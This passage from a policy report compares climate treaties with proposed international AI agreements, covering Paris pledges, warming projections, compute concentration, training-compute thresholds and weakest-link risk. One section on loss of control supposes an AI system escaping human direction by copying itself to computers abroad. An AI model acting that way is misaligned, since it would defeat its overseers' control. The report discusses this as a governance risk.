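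UNEP expects 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep all their pledges. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) gives two more UNEP projections, 2.7 °C if countries keep only the pledges that don't depend on foreign help and 2.1 °C if they keep all their pledges and meet their long-term net-zero targets.

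### How the Paris Agreement combines the two approaches

The Paris Agreement is open to every party to the climate convention, but it lets each one set its own target. Its binding duties are mostly procedural. Every party must submit an NDC every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its progress. Each new NDC is supposed to go further than the last. Every five years the parties also hold a "global stocktake", which compares their combined progress with the agreement's aims. The second ends in 2028. A compliance committee can question a party that has not submitted an NDC, but it can't impose a penalty.

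Many countries have been late even with these duties. Tandon and Keating report that 95% missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest NDCs, and only 64 parties had submitted or announced one by September. About two-thirds of countries had done so by the time of UNEP's 2026 report.

A change on the last day of the Paris conference shows how much the agreement depended on one large emitter, the United States. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" set emissions targets for their whole economies, where earlier drafts had used "should". American lawyers feared that this binding duty would require the Senate's approval. The secretariat included the change back to "should" in a list of minor corrections it read aloud, and the conference adopted the text.

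### What the United States and China contributed

On 12 November 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and non-fossil sources to supply about 20% of its energy by 2030. None of these targets was legally binding.

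Todd Stern, who negotiated the announcement for the United States, credits it with giving the Paris talks a decisive push. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the texts partly support him. The announcement referred to countries' common but differentiated responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances". That phrase loosened the old division between industrialised and developing countries. The COP in Lima repeated it a month later, and it is now in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement.

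The United States and China also helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly. At least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of world emissions had to join first. The two countries, which accounted for about 38%, formally joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the US presidential election. No party could give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the first US exit came only near the end of his term.

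But governments had already settled much of the Paris Agreement's design in the universal talks. In Durban in 2011, they agreed that the new deal would apply to all parties. In Warsaw in 2013, a year before the Beijing announcement, the COP invited every country to prepare its own contribution. The EU had also adopted its 2030 target in October 2014. The announcement probably made a universal agreement easier to reach, but nobody can know what Paris would have produced without it.

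The announcement did not guarantee that the targets would be met. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that US emissions in 2024 were about 20% below 2005 levels. They rose in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*, so the United States missed its target. By 2024, China had almost reached its target of a 20% share for non-fossil energy. The target may have been easy, or clean energy may have become cheaper than China's planners expected.

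### Did Paris lower projected warming from 5 °C to 2.6 °C?

At COP31 Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said the Paris Agreement had helped lower projected warming from almost 5 °C to 2.6 °C, according to National Herald. His starting figure has varied. A year earlier, Stiell (2025), in *Paris Agreement proves that global cooperation is delivering progress*, spoke of "up to 5 degrees". In December 2026, Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, put warming without UN cooperation at "well over 4C". Other organisations start lower:

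| Comparison | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiell at COP31 | Almost 5 °C | 2.6 °C | Almost 2.4 °C |
| Stiell, December 2026 | Well over 4 °C | About 2.6 °C, if countries keep all current pledges | More than 1.4 °C |
| UNEP, policies | Just below 4 °C, under the policies of 2015 | 2.8 °C, under current policies | Just over 1 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, policies | 3.6 °C, under the policies of 2015 | 2.7 °C, under current policies | 0.9 °C |
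| UNEP, pledges | 3–3.5 °C, under the pledges of 2015 | 2.6–2.7 °C, under current pledges | Roughly 0.4–0.8 °C |

The higher starting figures probably come from scenarios in which governments did little about climate change. In October 2015 Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate secretariat at the time, said that before countries made their pledges for Paris, many projections had put warming at four, five or more degrees. The best-known high scenario assumed an enormous expansion of coal, and Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people had been wrong to treat it as business as usual. Anyone who starts from such a scenario credits Paris with the effect of policies that governments already had in 2015.

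Stiell's comparison also ends with a more favourable figure because it assumes that countries will keep their pledges. If both figures are based on government policies, the fall is about 1 °C, less than half of what he claimed at COP31.

UNEP and the Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, start from different warming figures partly because they use different probabilities. UNEP gives the temperature that the world has a 66% chance of staying below, while the tracker gives a median, with warming equally likely to be higher or lower. UNEP's figures would therefore be higher even if both groups expected the same emissions.

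The methods have also changed. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) notes UNEP's warning that this makes comparisons across ten years difficult. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3 °C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but Tandon and Keating report that new methods accounted for 0.1 °C of this. The projection for pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025 to 2.6–2.7 °C in 2026. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, told The Straits Times that the outlook had worsened because of the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions to past emissions.

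In *Emission reductions*, Angus (2025) objects more fundamentally that projections have fallen while actual emissions have kept rising. A lower projection can still reflect real change, since a new power station affects emissions for decades. But a forecast for 2100 also depends on what modellers assume about policy long after today's pledges expire. Forecasts for 2030 depend less on such assumptions, and they have fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected emissions to rise 16% by 2030 under existing policies. By 2023 it expected a rise of 3%.

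### Cheaper technology, national policy or the treaty?

Projected warming has fallen by about 1 °C since 2015 on a consistent comparison, but the projections can't show whether the Paris Agreement caused the fall, because much else changed over the same period. Both institutes behind the Climate Action Tracker still give the agreement much of the credit. NewClimate Institute (2025) quotes one of its experts, Niklas Höhne, saying the agreement brought investment and reforms that "would simply not have happened without it". Climate Analytics (2025) is almost as certain.

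Clean technology became much cheaper. Solar panels produced about 1% of the world's electricity ten years ago, and in 2025 they met nearly three-quarters of the growth in demand, according to *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Electric cars rose from one in a hundred cars sold to almost one in three. Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports that since 2015 clean energy capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters assumed, and solar about seven times as fast.

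Governments helped make solar panels cheap, mostly before the Paris Agreement. The panels' cost fell by about 97% from 1980 to 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's and Japan's subsidies, caused about 60% of that fall. Chinese factories then expanded production and lowered costs further. A few large economies did most of this through their own subsidies and industrial policies rather than an agreement among themselves.

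In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 to estimate how national climate laws affected emissions. After allowing for differences such as income, they found that each new law lowered a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year in its first three years and by 1.79% a year after that. They estimated that climate laws reduced world emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes. But governments often pass such laws when they already intend to cut emissions, so these estimates may include the effects of other measures.

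*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test. The researchers searched emissions data from 41 countries for sudden drops that other influences, such as economic growth, could not explain, and then checked whether a new policy coincided with each drop. Out of about 1,500 policies, they found 63 successful cases, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most cases involved more than one policy. The method misses policies that work slowly, including support for new technology, so it probably understates the total.

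Neither study shows how many of the policies resulted from UN talks. Research by Fankhauser and others on an earlier period found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws when other countries had done so. International cooperation could plausibly lower emissions this way, but countries can also copy each other without a treaty. The conference paper on collective reciprocity, discussed earlier, found an effect from the Montreal Protocol's limits on HFCs but none from the Paris Agreement.

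Even with perfect data, there might be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose emissions would be 100 with neither cheap solar power nor a treaty, 95 with cheap solar alone, 98 with the treaty alone and 88 with both. In this example, the treaty reduces emissions by 2 on its own but by 7 when added to cheap solar, because governments can afford bigger promises when clean energy is cheap. The treaty's share of the total reduction of 12 could therefore be anything from a sixth to more than half.

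The timing doesn't show which approach worked either. Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* shows that projected warming under current policies fell from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.7 °C in 2021 and then stalled. The Paris Agreement could explain the early fall, but solar power was also getting cheaper in those years, and the stall came while the treaty was in force and countries were submitting new pledges. The stall is also hard to explain by technology alone, because solar power kept growing quickly after 2021. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports that energy demand also rose, and that governments and companies kept building fossil fuel infrastructure.

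The stall coincided with a slowdown in national policy. The OECD found that countries' climate measures expanded by only 1% in 2024 and that their growth had been slowing since 2021. The change of government in the United States had a larger effect. Último Segundo reports that US policy reversals raised expected world emissions in 2035 by about 1.5 billion tonnes and projected warming by 0.1–0.2 °C, which could cancel between a tenth and a fifth of the improvement since Paris. The election did not make clean technology more expensive, so this is fairly good evidence that national policy matters regardless of technology costs.

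A country can save money and cut emissions by replacing an old coal plant with cheap solar power. Governments trying to limit frontier AI may have no equivalent option. A country may lose income or military advantage if it limits its own AI development, so it has more reason to demand that its rivals do the same.

### The forums compared

| Forum or agreement | Share of world emissions covered | Duties | Measured effect on emissions | After changes of government |
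|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 39% in 2010 for all 38 countries with targets; 24% without the US and Canada | Binding limits | Estimates range from none to about 7% in countries with targets, before leakage | The EU kept its targets; the US and Canada left |
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | More than half | None | None measured | Closed in 2011 |
| Major Economies Forum | About 80% | None | None measured | Lapsed in 2017, returned in 2021, probably dormant since 2025 |
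| G20 promises | About three-quarters | Political promises | None isolated | Summits continue; the US dropped most climate work in 2026 |
| Copenhagen Accord | More than 80% | Voluntary pledges | None isolated | Most terms passed into UN decisions |
| US–China announcement | More than a third | Two voluntary targets | None isolated | The US missed its target; China kept working towards its own |
| Paris Agreement | Nearly all at first; roughly 85–90% without the US | Binding duties to submit pledges and report; no binding limits | No effect in one study; projected warming fell by about 1 °C for several reasons | The US left twice; the other major emitters stayed |

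Kyoto is the only one of these forums for which published estimates of a reduction stand up to some scrutiny, and it covered a shrinking share of emissions. The other forums may also have had effects that haven't been measured. Researchers can compare countries that had Kyoto targets with countries that didn't, but almost every country joined Paris, so there are few non-members to compare with members.

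### Lasting rules, or a record of what states did anyway?

Supporters of universal talks can argue that the talks produced the only climate rules that outlasted the governments that made them. Lee points out that the talks survived the US rejection of Kyoto in 2001 and its first announced exit from Paris in 2017. The other large emitters did not follow the United States out. The five-year cycle continued, and net-zero targets, which covered almost no emissions in 2015, now cover about 70%. IIED argues that the universal framework made it politically damaging to do nothing, and that no bilateral deal or voluntary group could have produced commitments as large as those made in Paris.

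The record supports the claim about survival better than the claim about emissions. Countries have kept submitting pledges and reports, often late, but a pledge may only describe what a government already plans. Tandon and Keating report that Turkey and Russia are likely to cut emissions faster than they promised, while Britain and Canada are likely to fall short. The OECD found that net-zero pledges written into binding law cover only 17.7% of world emissions. Lasting rules have also come from outside the universal climate talks. The EU's carbon market has operated since 2005 under many different national governments and has had a measured effect on emissions.

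The opposing argument is that the COPs mostly recorded progress made by large states and markets. The United States and China settled important terms before the Paris conference, German and Chinese policies helped make solar power cheap, and a US election changed the world's projected warming more than many COPs did. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that national climate policies have reduced emissions in many places, and that coal and oil use have grown more slowly than forecasters expected.

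This account better explains the direct reductions, but it understates the treaties' role. The Kyoto Protocol gave EU governments a shared target, which their carbon market helped them meet. Its Clean Development Mechanism also paid for wind farms in China. Some of the national policies that reduced emissions might have been weaker or come later without the UN talks, though nobody has shown by how much.

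The history of solar power also gives little support to small forums. Germany did not need the Major Economies Forum to subsidise solar panels, and the Asia-Pacific Partnership was not the reason China built its factories. The best evidence for negotiating in a small group is still the Beijing announcement, which the United States and China used to help bring about a universal agreement.

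## Is frontier compute as concentrated as emissions?

Compute is far more concentrated than emissions. The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI compute, whereas the largest 16 or so emitters together produce 80% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But the compute figures are less reliable than the emissions figures, and a list of compute holders depends on what counts as holding a chip.

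### Who emits

In 2025 China produced 29.5% of the world's greenhouse gases, the United States 11.1%, India 8.3%, the EU 5.8%, Russia 4.8% and Indonesia 2.5%, according to estimates from EDGAR, the EU's emissions database, reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). These six, Brazil and Japan were the eight largest emitters in 2024 and together produced 66.2% of that year's total, according to EU Reporter. Many countries with shares of about 2% or less produced the rest.

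Cumulative emissions are spread more evenly. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) puts the total since 1850 at 2,651 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, including emissions from clearing forests. The United States produced 20% of this, China 13%, the EU 12% and Russia 7%. Some countries rank much higher on past emissions than on present ones. Britain has emitted 76 billion tonnes from fossil fuels since 1850 and India 66 billion, according to The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026), although India now emits almost 11 times as much as Britain.

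Compute has no history comparable to that of emissions. Most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old, so the total a state has acquired since 2022 is close to what it has now.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates where chips end up from customs records and production data. These data are meant to cover the whole market, but smuggled chips are a gap.

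Konstantin Pilz and colleagues took a different approach in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listing 500 large clusters of AI chips. The United States had about 75% of the clusters' computing power and China about 15%, though they estimated that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, uses Epoch AI's data on 482 clusters and puts the shares at 77.6% and 10.8%. The two approaches agree fairly well, but lists of clusters can miss secret ones, and Chinese owners have had more reason to keep theirs secret since the United States restricted chip exports.

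### Two ways to measure concentration

One measure is the number of states needed to reach 80% of the total. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) gives carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry for every country in 2024. Counting the EU as one emitter, the running total is:

- China, the United States, India, the EU and Russia: 64.1%
- adding Japan, Iran, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea: 73.8%
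- adding Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and South Africa: 79.9%
- adding Vietnam, the sixteenth: 81.0%

The answer is 21 if each EU country counts separately. It falls to 13 if the total leaves out international aviation and shipping, which belong to no country. The United States and China together account for 82% of compute.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, so it also takes account of how unequal the shares are. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. If one state has everything, the index is 1, and if ten states have equal shares, it is 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index.

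The index for carbon dioxide is about 0.14. China contributes 0.331² = 0.110, the United States 0.014, India 0.006, the EU 0.004 and Russia 0.003. All other countries together add less than 0.004.

For compute, the United States contributes 0.72² = 0.518 to the index and China 0.10² = 0.010. If no other state has a larger share than China, the remaining 18% adds at most 0.016. The index is therefore between 0.53 and 0.54, almost four times as high as for carbon dioxide.

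| Quantity | States needed for 80% | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 2024 | 16 | 0.14 | About 7 |
| All greenhouse gases, 2025 | At least 15 | 0.11–0.12 | 8 to 9 |
| Carbon dioxide since 1850 | At least 8 | 0.08–0.11 | 9 to 13 |
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 2 | 0.53–0.54 | About 2 |

The ranges and minimums allow for countries whose shares the sources don't give.

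### What if the data miss some chips?

Suppose the data miss chips equal to 20% of the recorded total. The result depends on where those chips are:

| Location of the missing chips | US share | China's share | States needed for 80% | Herfindahl index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 72% | 10% | 2 | 0.53 |
| China | 60% | 25% | 2 | 0.42 |
| Private US data centres | 77% | 8% | 2 | 0.59 |
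| Other states | 60% | 8% | At least 4 | 0.37 |

Hidden Chinese capacity would make China a much larger holder without adding a third state to the count. Hidden capacity elsewhere matters more to the count, since missing chips equal to just 2.5% of the recorded total would add a third state. The Herfindahl index changes less, and even in the last case it is more than twice the figure for carbon dioxide.

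These cases probably overstate the Chinese gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The world total passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so even the highest smuggling estimate is about 11% of it.

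### Three meanings of "holder"

Hosting chips, owning them and controlling their supply each give a government a different kind of power.

The host state can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. The shares above count compute this way.

Companies that own chips decide how to use them, and their home states can regulate them. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The dataset covers chips from five makers and misses some owners. Other American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave, also own large numbers of chips. If they and other American owners have another 9%, the United States alone reaches 80%.

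Control of the chip supply is even more concentrated, but several states share it. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the chips for almost all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory. The United States also applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can often block sales from factories in other countries.

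China hosts a large amount of compute, but its domestic supply of AI chips is weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

The three lists differ clearly in the Gulf. Microsoft runs data centres in the United Arab Emirates and said in November 2025 that it had US licences to ship Nvidia chips there. Those chips count for the Emirates by location, for the United States by ownership, and for the United States, Taiwan and the other states in the chain by supply. The Emirates could inspect the buildings, and the US government could stop the next delivery. An agreement that counted chips only by location would give the Emirates duties it could not carry out without an American company's cooperation. An agreement that counted them only by owner would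 leave inspectors without the host country's consent.

Counting by territory works better for emissions than for compute, because a government can normally regulate a factory on its own soil, whoever buys the goods. It may have less control over chips on its soil, because their owner can run them from another country.

### How well can anyone count them?

Governments estimate emissions from fuel by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content. Outsiders can compare the resulting inventories with trade and energy statistics. The EDGAR database provides separate estimates for all countries, using a consistent method based on the IPCC's guidelines.

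The totals are uncertain, especially for methane and land use. UNEP's margin of error for 2025 is more than 9% of its world total. Small yearly changes are harder to measure than a country's total emissions. EDGAR's data show that Russia's emissions fell by 0.1% in 2025, while Climate TRACE (2026), a coalition that uses satellite data, found that they rose more than any other country's. Business Standard's *India likely to meet climate targets as UNEP warns of global emissions* (2026) reports similar disagreement over whether India's emissions rose or fell. But no plausible correction would remove either country from the list of large emitters.

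Compute has no agreed national inventory. Epoch AI's world total relies on companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates. Its customs data depend on honest declarations. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling could explain the difference.

H100 equivalents are also a less exact unit than tonnes of carbon dioxide. Epoch AI converts each chip by its maximum speed at one kind of calculation, but real performance depends on the task. A chip can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do something unrelated to frontier AI. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading frontier developers. A state's total is therefore a better guide to what it might be able to train than to what it is training.

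Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 technical checks that governments could use. They vary greatly in readiness:

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss privately run data centres and customers who split work between companies |
| Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity | Usable now if the operator cooperates; 95% accurate in one set of tests | Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their work |
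| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now to find large sites | Can't by itself tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Chips that count their own operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | No working prototype |

The checks a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari also points out that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent way to verify the figures.

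Compute is still easier to restrict at the source than emissions. Nearly every country burns fossil fuels, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. If the major suppliers recorded every chip they sold, governments could track most new compute without waiting for chips that count their own operations.

### Why a fixed threshold loses meaning

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

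Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The current rate could be outside that range.

At the central rate, the computation needed for a given capability would halve 4.5 times in three years. A model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations would then need about 4 × 10²³, or 23 times fewer. At the slow end of the range it would need 6 times fewer, and at the fast end almost 150 times fewer. In every case it would fall below the EU's threshold, although it could do as much as a model that had been above it.

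Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years. The threshold therefore covers more and more models well behind the frontier. Raising it to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would exclude some of these but miss more of the smaller, efficient models. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which transfers ability to a model trained with much less compute.

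An emissions limit doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming no matter how efficiently a factory used the fuel.

A threshold could also decide which states count as compute holders. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, about 3,200 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. Many states could afford that many chips, which make up roughly 0.02% of the world's compute in January 2026. After three years at the central rate of improvement, about 140 chips would be enough to train a model of the same ability.

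A membership rule based on a fixed level of ability would therefore admit more states every year. A rule based on the current frontier would keep the group small for longer, but it would leave out states that could train models as capable as the ones that worried governments a few years earlier.

### Which members of the Major Economies Forum would qualify?

Of the forum's 17 members, only the United States and China clearly qualify as major compute holders. Three others control important parts of the supply chain. The emissions shares in this table are for fossil carbon dioxide in 2024:

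| Forum member | Share of emissions | Major compute holder? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.7% | Yes, by location, ownership and supply |
| China | 33.1% | Yes, by location, though it depends on foreign technology |
| EU | 6.2% | By supply only, through the Netherlands |
| South Korea | 1.5% | By supply only, through memory |
| Japan | 2.5% | By supply only, through chip-making equipment and materials |
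| India | 8.0% | No |
| Russia | 5.1% | No |
| Australia, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, United Kingdom | 0.7–2.1% each | No |
| France, Germany, Italy | Included in the EU's share | Not on their own |

Some of these judgements are close. Germany supplies the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, so a longer supply list could include it. Google DeepMind is based in Britain but is owned by an American company. The clearest differences from climate are India and Russia, which any serious group of major emitters would include.

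The forum also leaves out some states that matter for compute. The Netherlands has a seat only through the EU, although its own government decides on ASML's export licences. The United Arab Emirates may soon host far more frontier compute than most forum members.

Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes almost all advanced AI chips but is neither a UN member nor a party to the climate convention, and China would object to any forum that treated Taiwan as a state. The climate talks could manage without Taiwan, which produces about 0.7% of carbon dioxide emissions, but a group meant to control the chip supply could not. Such a group might be able to admit Taiwan as a customs territory, as the World Trade Organization does. Otherwise the United States would have to rely on its own export rules and a separate arrangement with Taipei.

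## What does it cost to leave states out, in climate and in AI?

Leaving a small emitter out of a climate agreement weakens the agreement very little, but leaving a state of the same size out of an AI agreement could do much more damage, because states' efforts may combine differently in AI.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually treated the amount of such a good as the sum of what each person contributes, and he described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody. His example, as *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts it, is an island where the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected from flooding. Under the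 best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the others. Discovering a vaccine follows the best-shot rule. A private American foundation paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.

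Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, whereas eradicating polio requires every country's cooperation.

The three rules also create different temptations to free-ride. An islander who builds a low dyke can't rely on a neighbour's high one, so free-riding should be weakest under the weakest-link rule. It should be strongest under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments.

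### What a climate agreement loses

Suppose a group of countries produces 80 of every 100 tonnes of world emissions and cuts its own by half. Whatever the other countries had planned, world emissions are then 40 tonnes lower than they would have been, minus any leakage.

If some production moves abroad and outsiders emit one extra tonne for every ten that the group cuts, the leakage rate is 10%, and the net reduction is 36 tonnes:

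share of emissions × cut × (1 − leakage rate) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

At a leakage rate of 25%, the net reduction would be 30 tonnes. Studies of Kyoto found leakage in some industries, but the group would still keep most of its reduction unless the rate were very high.

The emissions cuts lost by leaving a country out are roughly proportional to its emissions. If a country with 1% of the world's emissions stayed out instead of halving them, the world would lose a 0.5% cut in total emissions. If India, with about 8%, did the same, the world would lose a 4% cut.

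### Which rule fits which AI harm?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause. People may misuse AI deliberately, AI systems may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or harm may build up as AI spreads through the economy and society. The paper does not apply Hirshleifer's rules, but its categories help show where each rule fits.

The risk of misuse from released models depends mainly on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *GPS-Bench* (2026) traces such releases from GPT-2, which OpenAI first withheld and then released in 2019, through the spread of Meta's Llama weights by file-sharing in 2023. If nine of ten capable states forbid releasing a model that could help make a pathogen and the other allows it, people in all ten can obtain it.

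The same rule roughly fits loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. If a system can copy itself to computers abroad, strict rules in some countries may not contain it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and reports that researchers favour international agreements partly because national borders can't contain AI harms.

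AI's total effect on jobs is roughly the sum of its effects in each country. If employers in half the world's economy replaced workers more slowly, many people would keep their jobs for longer, even if the other half did nothing. Countries can also soften the effects at home through taxes and benefits. Scholefield and colleagues leave labour-market harm and inequality out of their review because the treaty proposals do not directly apply to them.

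These cumulative harms may still be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 12% for dangerous AI capabilities. But "catastrophic" could mean losses of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so the two figures may describe very different harms.

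Some defences depend on the single most successful effort. For example, one laboratory could discover a way to make AI systems more reliable, and every developer could then use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety research project with exceptional computing power and access to models, partly because countries may otherwise spend too little on research that benefits everyone. A few rich states could pay for such a project without waiting for other states to join.

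But the discovery protects people only if developers use it. The proposal recommends broad membership in the long run, so that the research influences how developers build AI around the world. Barrett similarly treats inventing a vaccine as a best-shot good but preventing a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country can reach the others.

### Five capable outsiders

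The risk from states outside an AI agreement can add up quickly. Suppose five such states can each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), and stricter rules for the agreement's members can't lower it.

Now suppose that joining the agreement reduces a state's yearly chance of causing a disaster to 0.2%, and that the original members add no risk at all:

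| Who joins | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four of the five | 2.8% | 25% |
| All five | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Persuading four of the five states to join removes most of the risk. This would not happen under a strict weakest-link rule, as on Hirshleifer's island, where raising four dykes would achieve nothing while the fifth stayed low. When each state's chance of causing a disaster is small, the total risk is roughly the sum of those chances, much as total emissions are the sum of each state's emissions. But a state's contribution to the risk depends on how careless it is as well as on how much compute it has. The one state left outside accounts for about 70% of the remaining yearly risk, even if its AI industry is the smallest of the five.

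The states' chances might not be independent. If all five copied the same unsafe model, for example, their failures would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one disaster would be between 2% and 9.6%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example shows how the risks combine but not how large they are.

This arithmetic partly supports a small group, because few states can build frontier AI today and an agreement could include all of them without inviting nearly 200 governments. But leaving out even one careless state could defeat the agreement, so the group has to include even the capable states that are hardest to persuade. By contrast, a climate group could leave out Russia, as Victor proposed, and lose only about 5% of the emissions it might have covered.

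### When an outsider catches up

An outsider can also weaken an AI agreement without causing a disaster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a scenario in which NATO members and China agree to limit the compute developers can use to train a model. Some less capable states stay out. One of them then acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre.

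Members might now want to leave to stay ahead. Finke recommends letting them do so on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If members could see such projects coming, they could safely accept a longer notice period. He expects members to press other states to join, since he assumes the main risks threaten all of humanity.

When a state outside a climate agreement increases its emissions, members' efforts look less fair, but each tonne they cut still reduces warming. In AI, a state outside the agreement could remove much of the safety that members gained by keeping to an agreed limit if it passes that limit itself. A small AI agreement may therefore need to monitor states that can't yet pass the limit, and the list of states to monitor will grow as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

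### Would capable states be careful anyway?

Hirshleifer's theory gives some reason for hope, because if one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, a state can't rely on others to be careful on its behalf. He used similar reasoning to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

But while an islander who builds a low dyke saves only the cost of building it higher, a state that takes risks with AI may also gain money or military power over its rivals. And if it expects a rival to be careless, its own restraint protects it less. Barrett sees the same problem in defending against bioterrorism. A country receives only part of the benefit of preventing an attack and can't count on others to prevent one, so it is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example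 by stockpiling vaccines.

The eradication of smallpox shows how states can strengthen a weak link. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, so richer ones helped to pay. The campaign needed about $100 million in outside aid and has saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year. Members of an AI agreement could similarly pay for safety testing or computer security in states that lack the money or skills. But the countries that still had smallpox wanted to be rid of it, and aid would help less with a state that has the money and skills and takes risks to get ahead.

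### How AI development could move elsewhere

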